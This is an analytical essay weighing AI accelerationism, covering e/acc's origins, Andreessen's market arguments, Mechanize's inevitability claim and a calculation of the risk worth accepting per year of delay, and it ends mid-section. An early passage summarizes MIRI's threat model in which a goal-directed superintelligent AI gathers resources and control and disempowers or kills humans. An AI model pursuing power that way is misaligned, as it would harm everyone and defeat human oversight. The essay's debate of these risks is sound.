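# AI accelerationism and whether its supporters would gain from winning

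## What is AI accelerationism, and who holds it?

AI accelerationism is the view that artificial intelligence should be developed faster, with few limits from law or from agreements among the companies that build it. People in Silicon Valley first used the word for effective accelerationism (e/acc), a small online movement of 2022. Journalists then extended it to investors, engineers, researchers and politicians, many of whom do not call themselves accelerationists. Chinasa Okolo's *Science* editorial, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), defined it as the idea that AI development should speed up without restraint to bring about radical social change. Marketplace's radio report *For some “AI accelerationists,” the goal is superhuman intelligence ASAP* (2025) defined it more bluntly as creating superhuman intelligence as quickly as possible. Songyee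 Yoon, who invests in AI companies, told the programme that accelerationism comes in degrees, since most people in tech want AI to improve in some way.

These definitions combine two claims. The first is that it would be good to have more capable AI sooner. The second is that governments should not slow AI down and, on stricter versions, that companies should not agree to slow it down either. A person can hold one without the other. A government that spent public money to speed up AI but required a license for every large model would accept the first claim and reject the second. An engineer who thinks that today's systems are harmless and that regulation mostly protects big firms from small ones might oppose regulation without wanting AI to develop faster. So evidence that a particular law works badly does little to show that faster development is good, and someone who doubts that it is good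 may still have sound reasons to oppose the law. "Accelerationist" in the broad sense covers anyone who wants AI development to go faster, or who at least wants no law or agreement to slow it.

### Superintelligence, alignment and catastrophe

Three terms are central to the disagreement. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, including designing better AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern system on data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so they have to infer what it will do from how it behaves in tests. Catastrophe, in this dispute, usually means that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

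The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has worked on these risks since 2005, combines the three into one argument. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev on the politics of AI risk, sets out the steps. AI companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals, because goal-directed behaviour is worth money. If a system were smarter than people and had different goals, it would gather resources and control to pursue them. Keeping humans around would seldom be the most efficient way to achieve those goals, so people would lose power or die, either because the system acted against them or as a side effect of its actions.

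Accelerationists mostly deny that the chain holds. Many in e/acc think the risk is negligible and that, if it were real, many AI systems competing in a market would contain it better than a regulator could. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Marketplace that he kept encountering the idea that AI cannot cause large-scale harm at all. Chaudhry is an opponent, though, and e/acc's founders would reject that description of their view. "Bayeslord", a pseudonymous founder, complained that people kept accusing e/acc of opposing alignment work, which he called valuable "reliability engineering".

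### What e/acc took from Nick Land

The word "accelerationism" is older than the AI movement and began as a criticism. Benjamin Noys, a British theorist, coined it around 2010 for certain French thinkers of the 1970s. Marx had claimed that capital is its own barrier, and they proposed to overcome this barrier by intensifying capitalism until it dissolved. Noys summed up their position as "the worse the better", a phrase Alex Williams quotes in an essay for e-flux. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective at the University of Warwick, combined the idea with cybernetics, rave music and cyberpunk fiction, and dropped the hope of getting beyond capitalism. Land's 2017 summary, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other with growing intensity and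 for no purpose outside the loop. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. In 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek tried to build a left-wing version that would turn capitalist technology to collective ends, which Land thought incoherent.

In the AI movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) treat capitalism as a form of intelligence and credit Land with stressing the same idea. They also look forward to a "technocapital singularity", the limit towards which the whole process runs. But they drop Land's nihilism. Land's loop grows for its own sake, whereas the two founders think that larger and smarter civilisations are worth having and that people should help to bring them about. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, also records a separate use of "accelerationism" by far-right extremists who commit violence in the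 hope of speeding up social conflict. These extremists share little with the AI movement except the name.

### From a Twitter conversation to the OpenAI boardroom

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, grew out of online conversations early in the Covid pandemic. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist working on machine learning at a large technology company, posted on Twitter as "Beff Jezos" and spent his nights in voice chats with a handful of other anonymous accounts. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed on diyhpl.us (2023), he recalled that they bonded by mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and considers AI one of the gravest risks. The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism. Verdon announced it in May 2022 in a post that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost".

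*Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic history, appeared in The New Atlantis in early 2024. She thinks accelerationism's appeal had as much to do with morale as with AI. Verdon told listeners that big technology companies taught their engineers to feel guilty about powerful technology, and that he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". That helps explain why the tag spread among founders who did no AI work.

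ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave the movement something specific to oppose. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. In May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Asparouhova points out that this looked odd to technologists who were used to defending their inventions against outsiders, because the builders themselves were raising the alarm before any demonstrable harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" on their profiles. Andreessen wrote the two essays that brought the movement's outlook to a wider public, "Why AI Will Save the World"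 in June 2023 and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. Both argue for growth and open markets and against the people who would restrain them.

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO* describes four chaotic days in which the company went through two replacement chiefs, Altman might have moved to Microsoft, and nearly all the staff threatened to resign. Altman returned, two directors associated with effective altruism lost their seats, and former treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board.

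Several journalists saw this as a win for accelerationists. *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* (2023), an opinion piece in Scientific American, called it a "resounding victory" for them, and meant this as criticism. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that "the utopians are in the driver's seat". A source told The Free Press that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset".

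That last claim is hard to believe. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, signed the staff letter even though, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later account of the affair, both had been documenting Altman's conduct for the board. People signed for more than one reason. The same account reports that directors were surprised to find that Altman personally owned the company's start-up fund (he said that he did not benefit from it), which is a complaint about candour, not speed. The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) reported the fear that he was moving too quickly only as a rumour, alongside another about his side projects. Four months later, Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) noted that OpenAI was releasing only a brief summary of its investigation and that the directors who fired him had never given a full account.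 Outsiders cannot say with confidence that the firing was about the pace of AI.

The effect is clearer than the motive. OpenAI's founders had given a nonprofit board the power to remove the chief executive, and Altman had called that power important, but when the board used it, the decision was reversed in less than a week. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said in WIRED's article *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Axios reported that the company had returned to Altman's original strategy and was moving at "warp speed". This was a small policy win for those who wanted speed, meaning a gain in control over the rules and pace of AI development. It was not yet an outcome, meaning how AI eventually affects people's lives, judged by each person's own values. Altman's return also could not show whether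 the cautious directors and their allies were right about the danger.

That December, Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos against his will. The magazine relied partly on a voice comparison by forensic analysts at the University of Colorado Denver, and said that naming him was in the public interest. Verdon was by then running Extropic, a start-up that designs computing hardware for AI, so readers could see that the movement's best-known advocate had a commercial stake in its success.

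### Who wants AI sooner, and why

People arrive at accelerationism by different routes, and the route matters, because it determines what each of them would count as having gained.

The e/acc believers are the purest accelerationists and the most willing to use the name. Verdon and Bayeslord hold that life and intelligence tend to spread and capture more energy, and that humanity should help them do so. Others came to e/acc from older futurist circles. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian says he looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He saw in it everything the "extropian" mailing lists used to discuss, from mind uploading to space settlement. A Twitter poll of effective accelerationists found them split about evenly between left and right, which suggests that the wider following is politically mixed,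 but the poll was small and informal and does not prove much.

Investors and free-market advocates don't need the physics to support accelerationism. Andreessen, who considers himself an accelerationist according to Marketplace, thinks that markets discover what people want and that growth pays for everything else. Tan also belongs to this group. After the 2024 American election, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, welcomed the prospect of less "red tape". These people stand to make money from fast AI development, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but doesn't show whether those arguments are sound.

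A third group wants particular benefits soon, chiefly cures and economic growth. Its members are harder to classify as accelerationists. Jim O'Neill, a science investor who once ran a foundation for research on ageing, is a plausible example on the medical side, and The New Atlantis lists him among the tech figures drawn to e/acc. The economist Tyler Cowen is an example on the economic side. His book *The Great Stagnation* (2011) warned that the American economy had reached a plateau, and in 2023 he argued on his blog against halting AI over dangers that he thought nobody could forecast. Asparouhova places "progress studies", the movement that Cowen started with the businessman Patrick Collison, alongside e/acc rather than within it. People with these motives have a fairly modest stake in the rest of the programme, and would have little objection to a slower path that brought the same cures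 to the same patients.

Nationalists want their own country to develop advanced AI first. President Donald Trump's order of January 2025, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", presents AI as a race that the United States must lead, and Oldenburg and Papyshev see in it a shift towards "accelerationist and techno-nationalist rhetoric". Vice President JD Vance made the same case at the Paris AI summit the following month, when he told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Observers, rather than the nationalists themselves, call this position accelerationist. Nationalists care more about the gap between countries than about absolute speed, and could accept slower AI everywhere if the rival slowed down more.

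Finally, successionists think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humans. Land's "temporary host" is an early form of this idea, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training method called reinforcement learning, gave a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession". Verdon shares some of their views. Jezos and bayeslord say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", though they describe only "parts of e/acc", including Verdon's own, as outright post-humanist. He and his co-founder have also said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. Not everyone who puts the e/acc tag on a profile is a successionist.

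### The neighbours, and the quarrel over the name

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sympathises with e/acc in many contexts but declines to join it. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he proposed an alternative called d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. Buterin would speed up technologies that protect people and spread power in preference to others. He also wants more care with superintelligence than e/acc would accept.

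The cautious side wants to slow, pause or regulate the most advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their opponents call them "doomers" or "decels". They disagree about how strict the limits should be. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute sought an initial six-month pause, while MIRI wants an international halt or strict control, with an "off switch" for AI development. Several helped create the technology. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, signed the letter, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, left Google so he could speak about the risk. They generally do not regard AI as bad in itself. Oldenburg and Papyshev read even MIRI as accepting that an aligned AI could be a powerful force for good.

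Some critics of accelerationism are equally sceptical of predictions of an AI apocalypse. One is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses mainly on present-day surveillance, biased systems and badly paid labour. Its founder, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, dismissed the e/acc founders as fanatics with a "god complex".

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared these three camps by reading one manifesto from each: MIRI's "The Problem", Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and DAIR's statement of research philosophy. For each, they examined the future its writers hope for or fear, who wins and loses in that future, what part science plays, and how much room people have to choose. They found that Andreessen's text casts builders as heroes and regulators as obstacles, and dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". Their main criticism is that all three manifestos present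 the future as more or less fixed unless society adopts the remedy each proposes, which crowds out more ordinary and adjustable kinds of regulation.

Accelerationists can fairly answer the charge of fatalism. Andreessen explicitly rejects technological determinism, as the two researchers concede, and he would have little need to write a manifesto urging people to build if he thought abundance was coming regardless. MIRI can make the same defence, since it would hardly campaign for a halt it thought impossible.

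The choice of texts is a bigger difficulty. The researchers used a single investor to represent accelerationism because formal accelerationist organisations are rare, and they call their analysis a snapshot. They therefore describe the free-market strand, and say little about Verdon's thermodynamics and nothing about people who mainly want a cure for a disease.

They also build opposition to regulation into the definition, whereas Marketplace defines accelerationism by the wish for superhuman intelligence as soon as possible, so the two definitions don't cover the same people. For example, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported in November 2023 that people often called the camp of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher then at Meta, "accelerationists" because its members thought talk of doom was overblown and expected AI to be mainly a force for good. Someone can hold both beliefs without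 wanting to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Altman is also hard to classify, because he tweeted "you cannot outaccelerate me" in 2022 but told the Senate a year later that he wanted to work with the government to prevent harm.

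## Why do accelerationists think faster AI is better?

Accelerationists give four main arguments for speed. Verdon and Bayeslord appeal to physics, and Andreessen appeals to markets and to the dangers of a society that stops growing. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, appeal to the history of invention. Several of these arguments support growth in general. Someone can believe that growth is good and that markets usually produce it without believing that the few leading AI companies should build more capable systems as fast as they can.

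### The argument from physics

Verdon and Bayeslord set out the physical argument as a long string of bullet points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of the energy and give it off as heat.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism all grew out of this tendency, and each found new ways to capture energy.
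3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
4. People should help that growth along, and so follow what the two founders call the "will of the universe".

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who works on the origin of life. *Fuel Cuts, Part 2*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's PPEH environmental programme, traces England's idea to the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who won a Nobel Prize in 1977. Prigogine held that when an energy source pushes a system far from equilibrium, its particles tend to organise themselves into structures that shed more energy.

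England's version starts from a result about very small systems in surroundings at a steady temperature, such as a cluster of molecules in water. If a change in the cluster releases an amount of heat Q into the water, then:

chance of the change ÷ chance of the exact reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is roughly the energy of one random molecular collision. A change that releases ten times kT is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. Suppose light shines on the cluster. Some of its possible shapes absorb light well, and a cluster in one of those shapes has energy to rearrange itself. Once it has given off that energy as heat, it is very unlikely to change back. Over time, these changes may leave it in shapes that look designed for absorbing light. England calls this dissipative adaptation, and PPEH reports that he published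 two experiments supporting it in 2017.

England has been careful about how far the idea goes. In his 2015 paper, quoted in a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay about e/acc's use of the theory, he writes that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true". One of his worries is that the calculation averages over the paths the cluster could take, and rare paths that give off very little heat can distort the average. So it isn't enough to know that a shape usually dissipates a lot of energy. His separate formula for things that copy themselves may have a more serious problem. According to gentic.news, the physicist Artemy Kolchinsky argued in 2024 that it does not generally apply to replicators, such as bacteria, that decay into waste instead of back into their ingredients. That site is a weak source for a claim about physics, and even on its account dissipative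 adaptation survives. But Verdon and Bayeslord need far more than England claimed. They need a tendency that scientists have studied in small driven systems to hold for stock markets and galaxies, and they give no derivation to show that it does.

Even if the leap worked, it would not establish how fast to go. England's formula fixes the ratio between the rates of a change and its reverse, and that ratio would stay the same if both became a thousand times slower. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but the barrier between the two arrangements is so high that diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Similarly, physics could favour a galaxy full of intelligence and be just as consistent with people getting there fifty years later.

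The step from physics to ethics is even harder to defend, because what people should want does not follow from what the universe tends to do. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that does not justify withholding treatment. Entropy is also a strange goal. A black hole with the mass of the Earth would have far more entropy than the Earth does, yet nobody in e/acc wants to make one, so they evidently value something else.

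Verdon and Bayeslord can reply that they never hid that their case rests on values. They write of "faith" in the process and of spreading "the light of consciousness" to the stars. They also argue that societies that refuse to grow will lose out to those that grow, so anyone who wants their values to survive needs growth. Both replies are reasonable, but neither depends much on thermodynamics. The first is an ordinary moral claim that consciousness is good and more of it is better. The second is a prediction about competition, which leaves open what kind of intelligence would win. The two founders say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, which would think without experiencing anything, because it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they don't show that it would be. If they are wrong, AI could spread through the galaxy without containing anything they care about.

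If the argument were sound, it would show that the growth of civilisation over very long periods is worth promoting. A ten-year delay would have little effect on that growth compared with a permanent end to civilisation, unless AI carried on without humans, which Verdon might well count as success.

### Markets and mistakes

The same founders borrow a second idea from biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem is roughly that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in heritable fitness. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that a society should let many people try many things. They think regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system and suppress the variety it needs to adapt.

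Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argues from economics. Knowledge about what people need, and what it costs to supply, is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, thought that no central planner could gather it all. Prices convey it instead, because entrepreneurs can see from a high price where they can make money by solving a problem. A seller who misjudges what buyers want loses customers and must improve or leave the market. Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine" for these reasons, and he wants AI to develop within it.

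Andreessen includes AI in this account because he sees it as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He describes it this way in an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture firm a16z published. The essay also offers an explanation for why some AI companies ask for regulation, using the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". When America banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from it. On this view, people who sincerely worry about AI are the Baptists, and executives who want the government to shut out start-ups and free software are the bootleggers.

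Accelerationists have strong arguments against restricting AI. A licence that costs ten million dollars would inconvenience a giant company but put a small one out of business. Officials can't predict every use that nurses or machinists will find for a new tool. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, with the rest going to everyone else. If that holds for AI, a law that blocks useful products mostly hurts customers.

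But if most of a technology's effects fall on people other than the company that makes it, as the 2% figure suggests, then many of its harms may too. A company that bears a small part of the damage from an accident will take more risks than the public would want, just as one that keeps a small part of the benefits will invest too little. Buyers don't correct this, because they may be happy with a product that harms others, such as an AI that helps them make a dangerous virus.

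Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) made the milder complaint that Andreessen promised every child an AI tutor without explaining why tutors should come before clean water and food for the millions of children who have neither. Markets discover what people will pay for, and those children can't pay. Andreessen answers that growth creates the wealth for everything else, including welfare programmes, and that markets have lifted more people out of poverty than anything else. That answer is strong as history, but it defends markets alongside public spending, not markets without rules.

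Irreversible harms are a much more serious problem for him. Trial and error works when people notice the error, can stop it, and survive to do better. Selection in Fisher's sense works on a population in which some members fail and others carry on. If advanced AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to carry on, and there would be no customers to switch to a competitor. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, published in Fortune the day after the manifesto appeared, Meyer (2023) made a version of this complaint, saying that Andreessen talks about the lives AI could save but passes over the lives it might end.

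Andreessen replies that this kind of failure won't happen. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the fear a "category error". In his view, AI is not alive and evolution has not given it a drive to survive, so it has no more reason to turn on people than a toaster has. If he is right, AI's mistakes will be like those of other products, and markets can deal with many of them. But MIRI's argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on AI being alive, just as a chess program can take your queen without having feelings about winning. Whether companies will build systems that pursue the wrong goals is an engineering question, and it can't be settled by pointing out that AI isn't alive.

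His second reply is that governments also make mistakes nobody can undo. A regulator that blocks a good drug never meets the patients the drug would have saved. That is true and counts against bad rules, but it is less clear that it counts against all rules. Hayek was arguing against planners who tell factories what to make and at what price. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that a state could ban certain poisonous substances and still have a competitive market. Requiring an AI company to test a model before releasing it is closer to banning a poison than to planning an economy.

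Few companies can afford to train the largest models, so the frontier of AI is also an unlikely place for scattered trial and error. The market argument, if sound, is a good reason to let many people build things with AI and to write rules that small firms can afford to follow, but it is a much weaker reason for a handful of laboratories to race ahead with systems whose failures could be permanent.

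### Growth, stagnation and what a delay costs

Andreessen argues that waiting is dangerous too. He writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". When an economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, and he expects infighting, decline and finally collapse to follow. He says growth can come from population, natural resources or technology, but population is falling in rich countries and natural resources are limited, which leaves technology. He thinks AI is the most important technology because it can be applied to almost any problem. He also says that slowing AI will cause deaths, because better technology might prevent some of those from disease, car crashes and war. He calls preventable deaths of this kind "a form of murder".

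One argument for faster AI is about population. New ideas come from people, so a world with fewer young people may have fewer scientists and fewer new ideas. AI that can do research would fill the gap. Andreessen exaggerates the urgency when he says that the world's population may already be shrinking, since the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would grow until the 2080s. Still, the long-run problem is real, and people who aren't accelerationists could reasonably want AI to help with it.

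The argument compares growth with no growth, but hardly anyone on the cautious side proposes no growth. A limit on the most capable new models would leave existing AI in use, and companies would keep finding applications for it. Vaccines, power stations and batteries would keep improving. The proper comparison is therefore between an early boost from advanced AI and a late one. As a rough illustration, suppose the economy grows by 2% a year and advanced AI would raise this to 3%. If the AI comes five years late, the economy in every later year is (1.02 ÷ 1.03)^5 of what it would have been, or about 5% smaller. If AI would raise growth to 10% a year, the same delay makes the economy about 31% smaller, and people reach any given standard of living roughly four years later.

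Those losses are large, and for anyone who dies during the delay they are total. How many people that would be is a serious question. But growth doesn't seem to stop in either case. If the delay really is temporary, the world with the delay ends up just as rich a few years later.

An accelerationist can argue that a five-year pause on AI could last much longer than five years, because rules are easier to pass than to repeal and the officials who enforce them lose little if nothing gets built. Andreessen points to nuclear power as a precedent. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand American plants by the year 2000, but the country has fewer than a hundred today.

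This is Andreessen's best point, and the record on it is mixed. American regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban was still in place in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the aviation authority to lift it. But when biologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, they agreed on safety precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year and resumed work. A large biotechnology industry followed. The biologists had a specific list of questions to answer before they restarted, whereas nobody had set out what would end the supersonic ban. So the danger Andreessen describes is a good reason to give any limit on AI an end date or a test for lifting it.

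It is also unclear which kind of AI the argument supports. Each problem on Andreessen's list of past successes, from starvation to darkness, was solved by a fairly specific invention. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins can speed up drug research without being able to run a company or write its own successor. Accelerationists reply that all these fields lack general intelligence, and that progress with narrow tools still has to wait for human scientists to use them. They may be right. In the friendly interview *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis took the manifesto's main point to be that technology and economic growth can improve people's lives. On that reading, many people who want strict limits on superintelligence could endorse the manifesto. They could also support new nuclear reactors and faster drug approvals, which get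 the world out of stagnation without the risk in dispute.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

All three arguments so far assume that people can slow AI down, since otherwise urging them not to would be pointless. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) deny this, at least for the long run, in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, whose product gives them a reason to want their argument to be true. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quotes a New York Times report that the company is building tools to automate white-collar work "as fast as possible". Building such tools makes them accelerationists in the broad sense, whatever they call themselves.

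Accelerationists' first premise is that inventors discover technologies more than they create them. Once the necessary parts exist, somebody soon puts them together. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had developed separately for ten thousand years and yet had irrigation, money, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

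Their second premise is that people can hold back a technology only when it has good substitutes. A country can burn gas instead of using nuclear power, but nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, so several countries built them despite treaties. They argue that AI able to do any job would bring such large economic gains that any nation refusing it would fall far behind. They conclude that full automation will come whatever anyone does, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

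Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued for the first premise well before Mechanize existed. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, he notes that at least three tinkerers besides Gray had working telephones years before Bell, including Antonio Meucci, who couldn't afford to renew his patent. Without Bell, people would still have had telephones soon. Kelly has also looked for societies that gave up a technology. In *The Technium*, he discusses four, including Japan, which turned away from making complex firearms for two centuries and perfected the sword instead. He finds these cases striking mainly because they are so rare.

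Drago wrote the fullest reply, in *Technocalvinism*. (He also has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI meant to help workers compete instead of replacing them.) He points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never used them to carry loads. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex for well over a thousand years. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two millennia.

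Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Historians often attribute the absence of carts to a lack of animals to pull them. If so, a prerequisite was missing, as Mechanize would predict. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows. A believer in inevitability can also say that Mexico eventually got the wheel, since it has cars now. Drago calls that unfalsifiable, and he's right that a theory which allows a thousand-year delay is of little use for predicting the next twenty years.

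Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence of inevitability than it seems. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to chart how major inventions depended on earlier ones. Such a chart shows an invention's prerequisites, but not that the invention was inevitable once they existed, because it omits inventions that nobody made. And if AI arrives soon after its prerequisites, anyone who can limit a prerequisite can delay it. AI's most obvious prerequisite is an enormous quantity of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

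Modern cases test the argument better than ancient ones, because people in them knew what they were giving up.

Human cloning is the clearest example of a technology that people have held back from using. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists had used a similar method to clone monkeys by 2018. Nobody has produced a verified human clone. Many countries prohibit it and most scientists reject it, so a technology can stay unused for decades after most of the necessary methods exist. But cloning a person is risky for the child and offers hardly any profit or military advantage, which makes it easy to refuse. The refusal may also not hold everywhere. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied a similar taboo by announcing the birth of gene-edited twins, and he went to prison for it. Cloning therefore refutes the claim that people will build whatever they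 can, but it is weak evidence that they would refuse a technology as profitable as AI.

Several rich countries built far less nuclear power than they could have, despite its commercial value, partly because of costs, public fear and regulation. Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back from a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe, and claims that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s, including clean-air rules. Nuclear power shows that restraint can last for generations even when it is expensive. But France gets most of its electricity from reactors and China is building many more, so the case does not show that the whole world can agree on restraint. Barnett and colleagues' point about substitutes is also a fair reply, but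 Drago uses it against them. He argues that the lack of a substitute isn't always permanent, since solar power was a poor substitute for coal until governments and investors paid to improve it.

Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and for more than twenty years afterwards there were no supersonic passenger flights. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel and had few customers, so the American ban may not fully explain its end. Air forces kept using supersonic jets. This fits Mechanize's theory rather well, because supersonic flight gave air forces a decisive advantage but was a luxury for airline passengers.

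So the theory works best where it matters most for AI, and nuclear weapons look like its strongest case. Even there the record is less one-sided than Barnett and colleagues suggest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. South Africa built some and dismantled them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies strongly influenced how many countries got the bomb and when, though they did not abolish it. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects more generally that the inevitability argument treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. He accepts that people are bad at acting together now, but thinks they could get better at it, and that a civilisation that could act deliberately would be able to choose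 among technologies.

Barnett and colleagues concede much of this. They write that delaying a powerful technology or regulating its use "may be possible", and that only giving it up entirely seems beyond people's abilities. Most people on the cautious side want delay and regulation. If those are possible, restraint can change when AI arrives, under what rules, and who builds it. Who builds it may matter a great deal, especially to people who fear that China would build it first, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

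Drago also accuses Mechanize of hypocrisy, arguing that people who really thought automation was inevitable wouldn't need to found a company to bring it about, just as Marx wouldn't have needed to write a pamphlet calling for a revolution that history had guaranteed. This is a little unfair, because a person can think automation will happen anyway and still want it to happen sooner, or want to own part of it. *Human agency at stake*, an essay that sides with Mechanize on automation, likewise denies that the inevitability of automation is what limits people's freedom to act.

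Wanting AI sooner requires believing that it will be good, not just that it is inevitable. People try to delay death even though it is inevitable. In an early 2025 article that Drago quotes, Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, guessed that there was about a one in three chance of human wages falling below what a person needs to survive within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. He reasoned that if machines can do every job and their numbers can grow quickly, land and energy will limit production, and an extra worker will add very little. Andreessen argues the opposite, that technology drives wages up and that comparative advantage (the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others) guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The two claims are partly compatible, because comparative advantage ensures only that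 people will have something to sell, and what they earn from it may not cover their food.

Barnett still wants automation. Mechanize argues that people will live on investments, charity and government payments, and that democracies already tax the rich heavily to pay for welfare. Drago replies that in many oil states, where rulers don't depend on their citizens' work, most people have done badly. Mechanize points instead to Qatar, where citizens have done well. So even if full automation is certain, a worker with no savings would have good reason to want arrangements for sharing the money in place first.

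## How much risk is a year of earlier AI worth?

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths is easy to quantify. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), most of them from disease and ageing. If advanced AI would end most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean up to 62 million more deaths. This is the accelerationists' most serious argument, because it doesn't depend on thermodynamics or Hayek, and it holds even if the risk of catastrophe is well above zero.

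The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to worry about AI, now compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. The comparison doesn't settle when to operate, because a patient who accepts the risk might still wait a month for a better surgeon. Anyone who wants AI sooner has to say how much extra risk they would accept to get it a year earlier.

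### The break-even

Suppose developers could launch such an AI today, with a chance p that it kills everyone. Someone who cares only about living to see the world after AI then has a chance of 1 − p. If the developers wait a year, that person must first survive the year, and then survive a launch whose risk has fallen to some lower figure, p′. Call the yearly death rate m. Waiting gives the better chance when

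(1 − m)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

Because m is small, this is nearly the same as

p − p′ > m(1 − p)

A year's delay is worth it if it cuts p, the risk of being killed by AI, by more than m(1 − p), where m is the share of people who die each year. The factor 1 − p appears because dying during the wait makes no difference to someone the AI would have killed anyway. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so m is about 0.75%. Someone who puts the risk at 4% should accept a year's delay if it removes more than 0.72 percentage points of that risk. At a risk of 20%, the threshold is 0.6 points.

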